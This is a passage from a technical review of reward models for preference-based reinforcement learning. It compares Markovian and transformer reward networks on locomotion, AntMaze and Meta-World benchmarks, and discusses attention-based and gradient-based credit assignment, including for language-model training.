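| Walker, medium-replay | 68.8 ± 5.6 | −3.3 | −2.5 | 59.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 109.1 ± 1.3 | +0.8 | −1.0 | 108.5 |
| Cube, one operator | 98.8 ± 2.3 | +14.1 | +7.1 | 97.6 |
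| Cube, six operators | 90.0 ± 4.5 | −1.0 | +3.3 | 87.2 |
| Can, one operator | 76.4 ± 3.7 | +8.4 | +6.7 | 74.8 |
| Can, six operators | 53.6 ± 7.9 | +6.1 | +3.1 | 57.6 |

The retuned network averages 83.7, compared with 67.6 for the 2023 Markovian network and 79.2 for the transformer. Nearly all of its lead over the transformer comes from the hopper's medium-expert data. Without that dataset, the retuned network averages 81.0 and the transformer 80.7.

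That dataset is also a poor test of the reward, as Shin and colleagues' agents with a constant reward showed. Hejna and Sadigh took the transformer's scores from the original paper but trained agents for their own method with their own version of IQL. Kim and colleagues' agents had trouble on this dataset even with the task reward, averaging 73.6 with a deviation of 41.5, while a different implementation of IQL later reached 107.4. The 34-point difference may therefore have more to do with the agents than with the rewards.

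The medium-replay result for the hopper is more informative. Four runs scoring nearly 90 and one failure would produce its mean of 70.2 and standard deviation of 35.0. The 2023 figures suggest that only one run in eight succeeded. Since the labels and network size were the same, a Markovian reward can evidently fit these people's choices well enough for an agent to learn to hop. The transformer is still 14 points ahead, but the standard error of that difference is about 16.

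It isn't clear which change raised the scores. Hejna and Sadigh tested inverse preference learning without the random stretches on four datasets, and the scores dropped by only one to four points. If the stretches matter as little for the standard network, they can't explain a gain of 59 points on the hopper. The amount of training might explain it. The retuned network gets 20,000 updates on batches of eight queries, so with 500 labels it uses each label 320 times. At the settings Kim and colleagues give, the transformer uses each label more than 5,000 times. They don't give the number of updates for their Markovian network, but Hejna and Sadigh show that such a network can produce worse agents after too few or too many updates.

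Finding the right number requires either extra labels for validation or the trained agents' scores. Those scores are calculated from the task reward, which people who need preference learning don't have. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025) proposes making this use of the reward visible by stating how much tuning each method receives in the live environment. Comparing a freshly tuned Markovian network with the transformer's published scores may favour the Markovian network, just as the 2023 comparison may have favoured the transformer. The random stretches also helped only the Markovian network. Hejna and Sadigh consider them inapplicable to models with memory, because a stretch lacks the earlier part of the segment.

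AntMaze, where the transformer's lead had been largest, was not part of this retest.

### Both models in one code base

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* compares the Markovian and transformer reward models on more equal terms, using the human locomotion labels from 2023. It uses new implementations of both models, the same agent settings and five seeds. With IQL, the Markovian model averaged 77.7 over the four datasets and the transformer 80.6. With AWAC, an offline algorithm that imitates recorded actions more strongly the better they seem, the averages were 64.2 and 79.1. The hopper's medium-replay data accounts for more than half of the AWAC gap, but the transformer was ahead on three of the four datasets.

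These experiments also suggest a simple reason why learned rewards fail on the hopper. The labels don't determine whether the rewards are positive or negative, and an episode ends when the robot falls. Suppose every step of decent hopping has a learned reward of −0.5. A full episode of 1,000 steps adds up to −500, while falling after ten steps gives only −5, so the agent does best by falling as soon as it can. If the reward were +0.5 per step, it would do best by staying upright.

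For the hopper and the walker, both models therefore had a final layer that turned negative rewards into zeros. Without it, scores on some locomotion tasks collapsed, which shows how a Markovian network could have learned a sensible ranking of clips in 2023 and still produced agents that scored almost nothing. Kim and colleagues rescaled their rewards before training the agents, and the sign of the rescaled rewards may have mattered more on this task than whether the network had a memory. The final layer could also hide a difference between the models, however, because it builds in a preference for staying alive that the labels may not contain.

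### New labels from paid workers

Kim and colleagues had done all the labelling themselves. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) crowdsourced labels on a large scale, paying about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none of whom had worked in reinforcement learning or robotics. For each locomotion and maze dataset, the workers answered 2,000 queries about clips of 200 steps, or four seconds.

The workers received written criteria and five example judgements with an expert's reasoning. Yuan and colleagues also had experts label a small validation set, and discarded labels whose accuracy fell below a threshold. In a trial with clips of a car turning left at a crossroads, workers agreed with the experts 98% of the time when both the examples and the filter were used. The resulting labels are cleaner but less representative of what ordinary people prefer, because the filter removes people who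 see the task differently from the experts.

The comparison between the two reward models was not quite even, because the Markovian one was an ensemble of three networks, each with three layers and outputs between −1 and 1, while the transformer was a single network adapted from the code that Kim and colleagues had released. Yuan and colleagues trained the agents with three offline algorithms: IQL; conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the recordings; and TD3+BC, which modifies a standard algorithm to favour actions close to the recorded ones.

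The table gives average scores with crowd labels and, in brackets, with scripted labels. The locomotion group has nine datasets and now includes a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah. AntMaze has six datasets, two of them in a small maze. In the nine Adroit datasets, a simulated hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Markovian | Transformer | Task reward |
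|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Locomotion | 73.3 (73.7) | 69.1 (69.9) | 81.6 |
| IQL | AntMaze | 55.9 (58.9) | 56.1 (57.7) | 57.2 |
| IQL | Adroit | 49.3 (53.5) | 54.1 (55.4) | 59.4 |
| CQL | Locomotion | 50.1 (50.9) | 55.7 (52.1) | 78.3 |
| CQL | AntMaze | 37.1 (29.3) | 50.1 (45.6) | 50.7 |
| CQL | Adroit | 40.2 (42.4) | 42.2 (41.6) | 2.1 |
| TD3+BC | Locomotion | 51.9 (74.8) | 71.8 (63.3) | 76.5 |
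| TD3+BC | AntMaze | 23.8 (28.4) | 25.4 (21.6) | 19.3 |
| TD3+BC | Adroit | 1.8 (2.6) | 5.6 (5.4) | 14.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average, especially in tasks with sparse rewards. They suspect that it captures key events in a way that resembles human judgement. The averages favour it in eight of the nine rows, but the results on individual datasets are less consistent.

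With IQL and crowd labels, the transformer scored higher on 13 of the 24 datasets, about what chance would produce. The Markovian model leads the locomotion average only because of the hopper's medium-replay data, where it scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7. Without that dataset, the transformer would lead by 74.9 to 71.6. Most of the gap in Adroit also comes from one dataset, the expert recordings of hammering. The Markovian model scored 91.2 there with a deviation of 62.3, roughly what two good runs and one bad one would give. Without this dataset, the Adroit averages are 44.1 and 45.0. Each combination had only three runs, so a single failure can move a score by 30 or 40 points.

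The transformer's 22.7 on the hopper is less likely to be bad luck, because the standard deviation was only 0.8, so all three agents must have scored nearly the same. Yet with CQL and the same labels, the order on this dataset reverses, with the Markovian model scoring 1.8 and the transformer 53.0. That reversal alone produces the transformer's lead in the CQL locomotion average. Without this dataset, the two models average 56.2 and 56.0. A difference in reward recovery should not change direction when only the agent's algorithm changes, so this dataset seems to test how well a particular reward suits a particular algorithm.

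The transformer's best result is its 20-point lead on locomotion with TD3+BC, spread over seven of the nine datasets. But the Markovian model's rewards from the same labels were clearly usable, since on the walker's medium-quality data they led to a score of 78.4 with IQL, though only 26.3 with TD3+BC. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how errors in step-by-step rewards learned from segment labels can make the whole procedure brittle. The transformer's rewards may cause fewer problems for a sensitive algorithm without being closer to what the judges wanted.

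The TD3+BC locomotion scores also repeat a pattern from 2023. Switching from scripted to crowd labels lowered the Markovian model's average by 23 points and raised the transformer's by more than 8. This would be expected if people judged clips in a way that only the transformer could represent. But with IQL, the same switch lowered both averages by less than a point. IQL agents may have made up for a flawed reward by staying close to good recordings, which is plausible for some of these datasets. Noise in the crowd labels is at least as good an explanation, because an algorithm that handles noisy rewards badly would show a difference between the models that a more tolerant one would hide.

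Several other rows are weak evidence about the reward models. In the medium and large mazes, TD3+BC failed with every reward, including the task reward. With CQL in Adroit, agents averaged 2.1 when trained on the task reward and about 40 when trained on either learned reward. A learned reward can't describe the task better than the task reward does, so some other property of the task reward, perhaps its scale, must have made CQL perform poorly.

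The published tables also seem to contain copying errors. For example, the walker's scores with the task reward, and their standard deviations, are identical to two decimal places under IQL and TD3+BC. The learned-reward scores are not duplicated between these two algorithms, but the apparent error is a reason not to rely on any single entry.

### What changed in AntMaze between 2023 and 2024

In 2023, with IQL and human labels, the transformer scored 49.4 over four maze datasets and the Markovian model scored 20.2. When Yuan and colleagues retested both on the same datasets, the transformer scored 51.1 and the Markovian model 51.7. Agents trained on the task reward scored lower in the retest, falling from 58.8 to 52.9. The Markovian model's large gain is therefore the change that needs explaining.

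The judges and their instructions may help explain the different results. The 2024 instructions were much like those of 2023, but they did not mention wandering, a fault that is visible only over time. A model with a memory might therefore have benefited more from the earlier labels.

This can't be the main reason, because the Markovian model also improved on the scripted labels, which involve no human judgement. Its average over the four mazes with those labels rose from 26.3 in 2023 to 57.5 in 2024, while the transformer's went from 50.0 to 52.7. The cause of the Markovian model's improvement must have worked for both kinds of labels, which leaves the amount of data, the network and the treatment of the rewards as possible explanations.

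The reward model now learned from 2,000 labels on segments of 200 steps. Kim and colleagues had used segments of 100 steps, with 100 labels in the medium maze and 1,000 in the large one. The new data therefore contained 40 times as many recorded steps for the medium maze and four times as many for the large one. This increase should matter in a maze, where a Markovian network has to learn from examples which positions and directions are good.

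Yuan and colleagues also tested their Markovian model with only 100 crowd labels. With randomly chosen queries and IQL, it scored 42.8 on the hopper's medium-replay data, about half its score with the full set of labels. In the medium maze with diverse recordings, it scored 47.0, down from 62.7. The 47.0 is doubtful because the same mean and deviation appear elsewhere as a result for CQL with all the labels. If it is correct, this network with 100 labels scored more than twice the 2023 network's 19.4 on that dataset, so more data explains only part of the improvement.

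The results in the large maze also suggest that something besides data was involved. The number of labels only doubled there, but the Markovian score rose from 24.3 to 49.9 with play recordings and from 5.9 to 22.0 with diverse ones. A shortage of labels didn't always hold the 2023 network back, since it had already reached 64.8 with 100 scripted labels in the medium maze with play recordings.

The networks differed in their use of ensembles and bounded outputs, both of which would help when labels are few. Averaging three networks trained on the same data partly cancels their errors on any one step, and bounding the outputs prevents a single step from getting an extreme reward. The transformer may get a similar benefit by basing each reward on many steps. If so, an ensemble gives a Markovian model much the same benefit without memory.

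The level of the rewards could also have played a part. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports that normalisation could have a significant effect on performance, though the rerun described above did not include mazes.

The combination of more labels and a steadier Markovian network seems the most likely explanation, and the change of judges seems the least likely. None of the retests trained the 2024 networks on the 2023 labels and the 2023 networks on random subsets of the crowd labels, all with the same agent code. That experiment could separate the explanations without new labels.

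The transformer may still have the advantage of needing fewer labels. In the medium maze, it did about as well with 100 labels in 2023 as with 2,000 in 2024. If a well-tuned Markovian network can't match that, the transformer could save a lot of human labour there, even though it loses its lead when labels are plentiful. The closest thing to a test of this is the doubtful figure of 47.0, which is well below the transformer's 65.3.

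With CQL, the transformer still led on these four mazes, 46.7 to 37.9. It did much better than the Markovian model in the large maze with diverse recordings (33.0 against 0.0) and much worse with play recordings (19.3 against 44.5).

### Robot-arm tasks with scripted labels

On many of the datasets in these comparisons, an agent can score well even when it is trained with a wrong reward. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as the reason for building new datasets from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a box or pulling a lever. A scripted teacher labelled the queries, and the agents were trained with IQL, with six seeds each.

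With 500 labels, agents trained on the Markovian reward succeeded an average of 40.4% of the time across eight tasks, and those trained on the transformer's reward 40.9%. With 1,000 labels, the rates were 43.8% and 38.7%. Agents trained on the task reward succeeded 86.1% of the time, so a better reward model could improve results a great deal. Agents trained on the transformer's reward were much better at pulling a lever (82.4% against 50.5% with 500 labels) and much worse at sweeping (43.1% against 79.8%).

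Two changes that left the Markovian network as it was did more for the scores. The first replaced the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula. If all rewards are positive, one can take the probability of preferring a segment to be its share of the two totals:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)}{\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)+\sum_t \hat r(s_t^2,a_t^2)}$$

For totals of 2 and 1, this formula gives the segment with the higher total a 67% chance of being preferred, compared with 73% under the Bradley–Terry formula. For totals of 20 and 10, it still gives 67%, while the Bradley–Terry formula gives almost 100%. The network therefore has to make one total many times larger than the other to give a choice a high probability, which spreads out the rewards of good segments. On four of the tasks, the new formula raised the Markovian model's average success rate from 30.2% to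 48.9%. The transformer with the Bradley–Terry formula averaged 43.6% on the same four.

The second change was to have the teacher compare each new segment with segments already in a ranked list, rather than judge unrelated pairs. A few answers determined the new segment's place in the list, so each answer implied about eleven labelled pairs. With the new formula and the same budget of 500 answers, the average on the four tasks rose to 73.4%. Real judges would have to be consistent enough to produce such a ranking, although the method tolerated a fair number of randomly flipped labels.

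Because these results use scripted labels, they can't show whether a memory helps with human judgements. But Kim and colleagues had also found a large advantage for the transformer with scripted labels in AntMaze, and if it came from some general strength, such as smoother rewards, one would expect it here too. On four other Meta-World datasets with scripted labels, the Markovian model did clearly better than the transformer in the new implementations in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. With AWAC, the Markovian model's agents succeeded 55% of the time on average and the transformer's 35%, and the transformer was behind on every task.

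## Using attention to decide which moments earned the preference, 2022–2025

When preference labels come from summing a task reward, as in the Meta-World tests, a reward model doesn't need memory. It still has to learn which moments led to each preference, and the labels provide little information about this. In Hindsight PRIOR, Verma and Metcalf use a transformer only for this problem. An ordinary Markovian network produces the rewards, and the transformer helps guide how that network assigns credit to moments during training.

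This division of labour avoids two difficulties with the Preference Transformer. Apart from discounting, the agent maximises the same unweighted sum of rewards that is compared with the preference labels, and it needs no memory to interpret its rewards.

### Sharing out the return

The transformer in Hindsight PRIOR is a world model, a network that learns to predict the next state of an environment from the states and actions in a segment. Training it requires no preference labels, so it can learn from everything the agent has done, while the reward network can learn only from the judged segments.

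At the end of a segment, the world model's attention weights show how much each earlier state and action contributed to its prediction. Verma and Metcalf average these weights over the network's layers and add each state's weight to that of its action. This gives each step a share $\alpha_t$, and the shares add up to 1. They assume that the steps which best predict the future also summarise the segment, and that judges attend to those steps. An earlier version, *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022), needed 40 comparisons to learn a usable reward on an 8 by 8 grid, while a method without such hints needed 96.

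The reward network first predicts a total for the segment. Hindsight PRIOR then divides this total among the steps according to their shares, and the results become extra training targets:

$$r_t^{\text{target}}=\alpha_t\sum_{k=1}^{H}\hat r(s_k,a_k), \qquad L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(\hat r(s_t,a_t)-r_t^{\text{target}}\right)^2$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the judge's choices, and $\lambda$ sets how much the targets count. The formula shows the extra term for only one segment, but training applies it to both segments of a pair.

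For example, if a three-step segment has a predicted total of 2 and attention shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the targets are 0.2, 0.2 and 1.6.

| Rewards | Total | Extra loss (before multiplying by $\lambda$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.95 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 1.6 | 2 | 0 |

The judge's choice fits all four sets of rewards equally well, but the extra term favours putting most of the reward on the third step. In practice the network can rarely match every target, because it has to give a state and action the same reward wherever they occur, while their share of attention varies from segment to segment.

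### What the targets get wrong

Attention shares are never negative, so all the targets in a segment have the same sign. Suppose a robot walks well for two steps and then falls, with rewards of 1, 2 and −4, which total −1. With shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the targets are −0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, so the extra term penalises the good walking along with the fall.

The targets also depend on the overall level of the rewards, which the labels don't determine. Adding 1 to every reward changes the rewards in this segment to 2, 3 and −3, the total to 2, and the targets to 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2, so the fall now has the highest target. The cross-entropy loss counteracts such mistakes, because falls will occur mostly in rejected segments, but the extra term doesn't help correct them. Hindsight PRIOR should therefore work best on tasks where the important moments are mostly good ones, such as grasping a handle.

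### Results with scripted labels

Verma and Metcalf added their extra term to PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021 in which the agent learns by trial and error while a judge labels its recent behaviour. Whenever the reward network changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience. Verma and Metcalf ran each method five times, testing on six Meta-World tasks and three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a collection of simulated bodies. A scripted teacher gave between 100 and 10,000 labels per task on 50-step segments.

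Each score below is the ratio of an agent's performance to that of an agent trained directly on the task reward, averaged over all of training. An agent that ends up just as good but learns more slowly therefore scores below 1. The last column gives the best score among three other extensions of PEBBLE, which create additional labels automatically, guide the agent's exploration, or use information about its performance.

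| Task | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | Best other extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Open a door | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Open a drawer | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Press a button | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Unlock a door | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| *Meta-World average* | 0.66 | 0.56 | |
| Walker, walk | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
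| Cheetah, run | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Quadruped, walk | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| *Control suite average* | 0.59 | 0.48 | |

Hindsight PRIOR had the highest score on all six Meta-World tasks, though more than half of its average lead over PEBBLE comes from two of them, window opening and sweeping. Some of its advantage is speed, as on the door-opening task, where its agents reached 100% success after about 350,000 steps, compared with about 550,000 for the best rival. On window opening, it also finished with a higher success rate, 100% compared with 80%. The locomotion results are less consistent. It scored much higher than PEBBLE with the walker and the cheetah but no higher with the quadruped, and one of the other extensions did better than Hindsight PRIOR on the walker.

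Verma and Metcalf also flipped 20% of the labels, and Hindsight PRIOR still beat PEBBLE trained on perfect labels. They ran this test only on the window task, where Hindsight PRIOR already had one of its largest leads, so it may not stay ahead with that many wrong labels on other tasks.

Because the labels were scripted and the reward was Markovian, the gain must come from better use of the same labels, most likely through better credit assignment, rather than from a better account of human memory. However, Verma and Metcalf measured this only through the agents' performance and did not report how closely the rewards for single steps matched the task reward.

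### Which part of the method helps

Dividing the total equally among the steps performed about as well as PEBBLE, and slightly better on some tasks, but not as well as attention. Equal sharing smooths the rewards within a segment by pulling them towards their average, so this result suggests that such smoothing alone does not explain attention's better performance.

Verma and Metcalf also tested whether the reward network simply benefits from information about how the environment works. They replaced the extra targets with a training term that teaches the network to represent two situations similarly if they have similar rewards and lead to similar futures. This improved on PEBBLE only slightly, so the way Hindsight PRIOR distributes the return seems to matter in itself.

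The exact shares seem to matter less. In another variant, Verma and Metcalf rescaled the attention weights to make them differ more from equal sharing, and performance stayed about the same. But their formula limits the largest share to about 2.7 times the smallest, so it would have flattened any sharp peaks in the original weights. Fairly mild differences between the shares were therefore enough for the full benefit.

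When $\lambda$ was so large that the extra targets overwhelmed the judge's choices, the agents learned nothing. Verma and Metcalf conclude that the attention identifies critical moments but not the task. Another, simpler reason is that the targets are shares of the network's own prediction. A reward of zero everywhere therefore fits them perfectly, and multiplying all the rewards by −1 doesn't change the fit. The network can learn which segments are good only from the judge's choices.

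These tests don't shuffle the attention shares within each segment, which would be a useful control. Shuffling would keep the shares just as uneven but assign them to different steps. If performance stayed the same, the benefit would come from the unevenness and not from the world model's choice of steps.

### What judges attend to

Hindsight PRIOR assumes that people judging a clip attend to the steps that help predict the future. Verma and Metcalf base this on psychological research showing that people attend selectively, but that research doesn't show that people attend to the same steps as a next-state predictor. They acknowledge that they did not test whether they do, and that different people may find different moments important.

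A world model's attention may not show which moments mattered to a human viewer. If the recorded state is complete, the last state and action are enough to predict the next state, so a good world model could ignore everything earlier. In the examples that Verma and Metcalf examined, the world model still gave weight to earlier moments. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a character jumps from a platform to a rope, it gave weight to the moment of take-off. A human viewer might plausibly do the same, but one jump is weak evidence. A viewer may also care about things that have little effect on the future, such as a robot waving its free arm about while it opens a drawer.

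Eye-tracking offers some indirect evidence. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared maps of human and agent attention in six Atari games. For the agents, the researchers blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. For people, they used a model that predicts gaze from recordings of expert players. The correlation between the human and agent maps was 0.17 for untrained networks and 0.32 after training. Within each game, the agents' scores tended to rise as their maps became more like the human ones.

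A correlation of 0.32 is modest, and an untrained network reaches about half of it by responding to conspicuous shapes and colours. The rest came from training the agents to earn reward. One agent, for example, learned to focus on the chicken it had to steer across a road. The world model in Hindsight PRIOR never learns what brings reward, so its attention may well match human attention less closely than these agents' attention did. The eye-tracking study that Kim and colleagues cite also links attention to reward.

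How far ahead an agent plans also affected how closely its attention matched human gaze. The match was closest with a discount factor of 0.9. With 0.9999, an agent playing *Breakout* attended mainly to the number of lives left, which human players rarely look at. Guo and colleagues point out that gaze may not reflect everything players have in mind, because they can remember the number of lives without looking at it.

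These results are about places on a screen, but credit assignment is about moments in time. They also come from people who were playing, and someone comparing two finished clips may look for different things. They therefore give some support for the idea that networks and people pick out similar things after learning the same task, but almost none for the specific assumption behind Hindsight PRIOR.

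### Asking the judges

Judges could also say which moments mattered. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) lets them mark the important steps in both segments after choosing between them. An extra loss then trains the reward network to be more sensitive to its input at the marked steps than elsewhere. In tests on three simulated robots with 700 comparisons each, the marks could speed up learning. But a program made both the choices and the marks, so the tests don't show whether people can mark steps reliably or how long that would take.

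People may find it easier to give reasons in words. *PREDILECT* (2024) turns each reason into a feature of the behaviour, whether its value is high or low, and whether that is good or bad. It then finds the matching part of the preferred segment. If someone objects that a robot went too fast, for example, the method can find the fastest stretch and mark it as bad. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people select reasons from a fixed set, and the reward model learns to predict them along with the reward for each step.

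These methods can give a moment negative credit, which attention shares can't do in a segment with a positive total. Researchers could also use marks from people to test Hindsight PRIOR's assumption directly, by checking whether the world model's attention peaks at the marked steps.

### Weights from one expert demonstration

The expert-based weights in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* are an alternative to attention. The method, called search-based preference weighting, measures the distance $d_t$ from each step of a segment to the most similar state and action in a demonstration. The weight of the step is

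$$w_t=\frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{H}\exp(-d_k/\tau)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour the closest steps. For example, with $\tau=0.7$, distances of 0.5, 0 and 1 give weights of 0.28, 0.58 and 0.14. The segment's score is the weighted sum of its rewards, and the Bradley–Terry formula compares the two scores as usual.

In Hindsight PRIOR, a step with a large weight should receive a large part of the total reward, but here the weight determines only how strongly the judge's choice affects the step's reward. An important step can therefore have a low reward while its neighbours have high ones, which avoids the problem of targets that all have the same sign. The weights apply only to labelled segments, so the agent receives the rewards without them, as with the Preference Transformer.

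The tests used eight robot-arm datasets from Meta-World, scripted labels, one expert demonstration per task and five runs. All agents learned with IQL. The table gives the average success rate over the eight tasks.

| Reward model | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | 45.2% | 42.5% |
| Preference Transformer | 34.4% | 39.0% |
| Listwise ranking | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| Markovian with extra expert comparisons | 47.2% | 44.9% |
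| Search-based weighting | 62.1% | 68.7% |

Search-based weighting beat the Preference Transformer on every task at both label counts. The largest differences were in sweeping, where the transformer failed completely, and closing a box, where it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

This comparison is uneven because the Preference Transformer had no demonstration to learn from. The method in the fourth row is a fairer test because it also used the demonstration, adding artificial labels that rank expert behaviour above other behaviour. It gained only about two percentage points over the plain Markovian model. Imitating the demonstration without any preferences also worked poorly. The benefit therefore seems to come from using the demonstration to distribute credit.

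Setting the temperature to infinity also tests the importance weights directly, because it makes them all equal. With 200 labels, this did clearly worse than any of the finite temperatures tested, and 0.7 did best. Kim and colleagues never ran the corresponding test on the Preference Transformer, so the case for importance weights is stronger here than it was for that model, which made them popular.

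### Two ways of using the same weights

One experiment kept the weights from the demonstration but used them as Hindsight PRIOR does, to divide the predicted total and create extra targets. On three tasks with 100 labels, this method succeeded 35% of the time on average, about the same as the plain Markovian model, while weighting the sum succeeded 49% of the time. With 200 labels, dividing the total succeeded 36% of the time and weighting the sum 61%.

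*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes the difference to a conflict between the extra loss and the preference loss. The fall example above shows how such a conflict can arise. This was not a test of Hindsight PRIOR as a whole, though. Hindsight PRIOR takes its weights from a world model, and its agents collect new experience as they learn, so later labels can correct earlier mistakes.

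In the same work, the Markovian model's rewards were almost flat over one segment of the box-closing task, while those from search-based weighting rose and fell much as the task reward did. The work's explanation is that training stops separating two segments once the preferred one has the higher score. This isn't quite right, because the slope of the loss shrinks only gradually as the gap between the scores grows. A more likely cause is that each label pushes the rewards of all steps in a segment equally.

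In the peg-unplugging task, search-based weighting also matched the distribution of the task reward much more closely than the Markovian model did. It gave most steps very little reward and a few steps a lot, while the Markovian model rated most steps as average. A model could match the distribution and still reward the wrong steps, but the gain in success on this task, from 28% to 63% with 200 labels, makes that unlikely.

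### A small test with human labels

Experienced annotators also labelled 200 pairs on each of two tasks, closing a box and sweeping an object into a hole. Agents trained with search-based weighting closed the box 56% of the time, compared with 19% for those trained with the Preference Transformer, and swept the object into the hole 70% of the time, compared with 39%. The test did not include a Markovian model without weights, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed with human labels.

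The results are consistent with people choosing based on a few key moments, but also with people adding up the value of every moment. Search-based weighting did well with scripted labels, which are computed by adding up those values. On both tasks, success also requires the robot to do roughly what the expert did, which favours weights based on similarity to an expert.

### Sharing out a language model's score

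Reward models for language models already read a whole answer, but they usually give it a single score at the end. The model that writes the answer chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the credit problem also arises in its training. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention in its last layer. The shares add up to the original score and later rewards aren't discounted, so every complete answer earns the same total and the best policy doesn't change. Unlike Hindsight PRIOR, this method leaves the reward model as it is and only changes when the rewards arrive.

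In dialogue training, the average score was 6.55 with attention, 6.44 with equal sharing and 5.78 with the whole score at the end, so most of the gain came from spreading the score rather than from using attention to do it. On film reviews, attention clearly helped, scoring 8.32 against 6.60 for equal sharing. Attention again gives every token credit of the same sign. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *SCAR* that it tends to favour the last tokens, and in one of their examples the final full stop gets a large share of the credit. They instead estimate how much each part of an answer raises or lowers the score, so credit can be negative. Summaries from their model beat those from a model trained with attention in 60% of comparisons judged by another language model.

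More recent methods often use the attention of the model that generates the answer. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) use it to find pivotal tokens in a chain of reasoning and give those tokens more credit. Chan and colleagues had earlier tried the generating model's attention on film reviews and found that it worked about as well as a single score at the end.

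Other methods use gradients, which measure how the score would respond to a small change in each token. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, used gradients to divide the score for each reasoning step among its tokens, which raised average accuracy on mathematics problems from 50.6% to 53.8%. Allowing negative credit lowered accuracy to 52.6%, so excluding it isn't always a handicap.

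Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, found that the method of Wu and colleagues did no better than equal credit on general instructions. Its win rate against reference answers was 36.4%, compared with 37.4% for equal credit. Their own gradient-based weights reached 49.6%. When they shuffled these weights among the tokens of each answer, the win rate fell to 32.6%, which is good evidence that the gain depended on giving credit to the right tokens.

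## Later transformer encoders for segments: PrefMMT and SARA, 2024–2025

PrefMMT and SARA keep the Preference Transformer's history-dependent reward but redesign the network that produces it, whereas some other researchers used attention only to help train Markovian rewards. PrefMMT processes states and actions separately before combining them. SARA drops the Bradley–Terry formula and rewards an agent for behaving like the clips that judges preferred. In their developers' tests, PrefMMT beat the Preference Transformer with only 100 labels per task, and SARA held up better when many labels were wrong. Only PrefMMT's tests included a Markovian model.

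### Separate encoders for states and actions

The Preference Transformer processes states and actions as a single sequence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *PrefMMT* that states and actions are different kinds of data, each with its own dynamics, and that people judge how well the two fit together. For example, people may prefer a robot to move a fragile object in a smooth arc, while a direct path is fine for a sturdy one.

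The Preference Transformer can already represent such combinations because its attention connects each action to the states before it. Even a Markovian network receives the current state and action together. The reason to use separate encoders is therefore that they may make these patterns easier to learn from few labels.

PrefMMT splits a segment into a sequence of states and a sequence of actions, turns each state and action into a vector of the same size, and adds a vector for the time step. A causal transformer with three layers then processes the states, and another processes the actions. At this stage, the vector for the state at step $t$ depends only on the states up to $t$, and likewise for the actions.

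A joint encoder then connects the two by cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from the other. For the states, the output is

$$z^S=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^S (K^A)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V^A$$

where $S$ stands for states, $A$ for actions and $d$ for the size of the keys. The mask $M$ gives later steps a weight of zero. If the scaled products of the third state's query with the first three actions' keys are 0, 0 and 1, the state takes 58% of its output from the action at the same step and 21% from each of the two before. A second formula swaps the roles, so that each action also draws on the states up to that point.

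After further processing, the network averages the outputs of both streams at each step into one reward, $\hat r_t$. The score of a segment is the sum of these rewards. The formula has no importance weights, although Zhao and colleagues write that this is not a simple equal sum, since attention shapes each reward. Leaving out the weights removes one weakness of the Preference Transformer, because the agent now maximises the same sum that is fitted to the labels, apart from the discount. The agent's rewards still come from the last position of a sliding window.

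### Scores with 100 human labels per task

Zhao and colleagues trained every reward model on the same 100 human labels per task and then trained agents with IQL, five times each. They used labels that Kim and colleagues had collected in 2023 for locomotion and AntMaze, and collected new labels for four Meta-World tasks with a robot arm. The table gives the averages over the four tasks in each group.

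| Tasks | Markovian | Recurrent | Preference Transformer | PrefMMT | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 69.5 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 88.3 | 76.0 |
| AntMaze | 17.3 | 9.4 | 41.1 | 56.4 | 48.8 |
| Meta-World (% success) | 63.3 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 73.1 | 62.6 |

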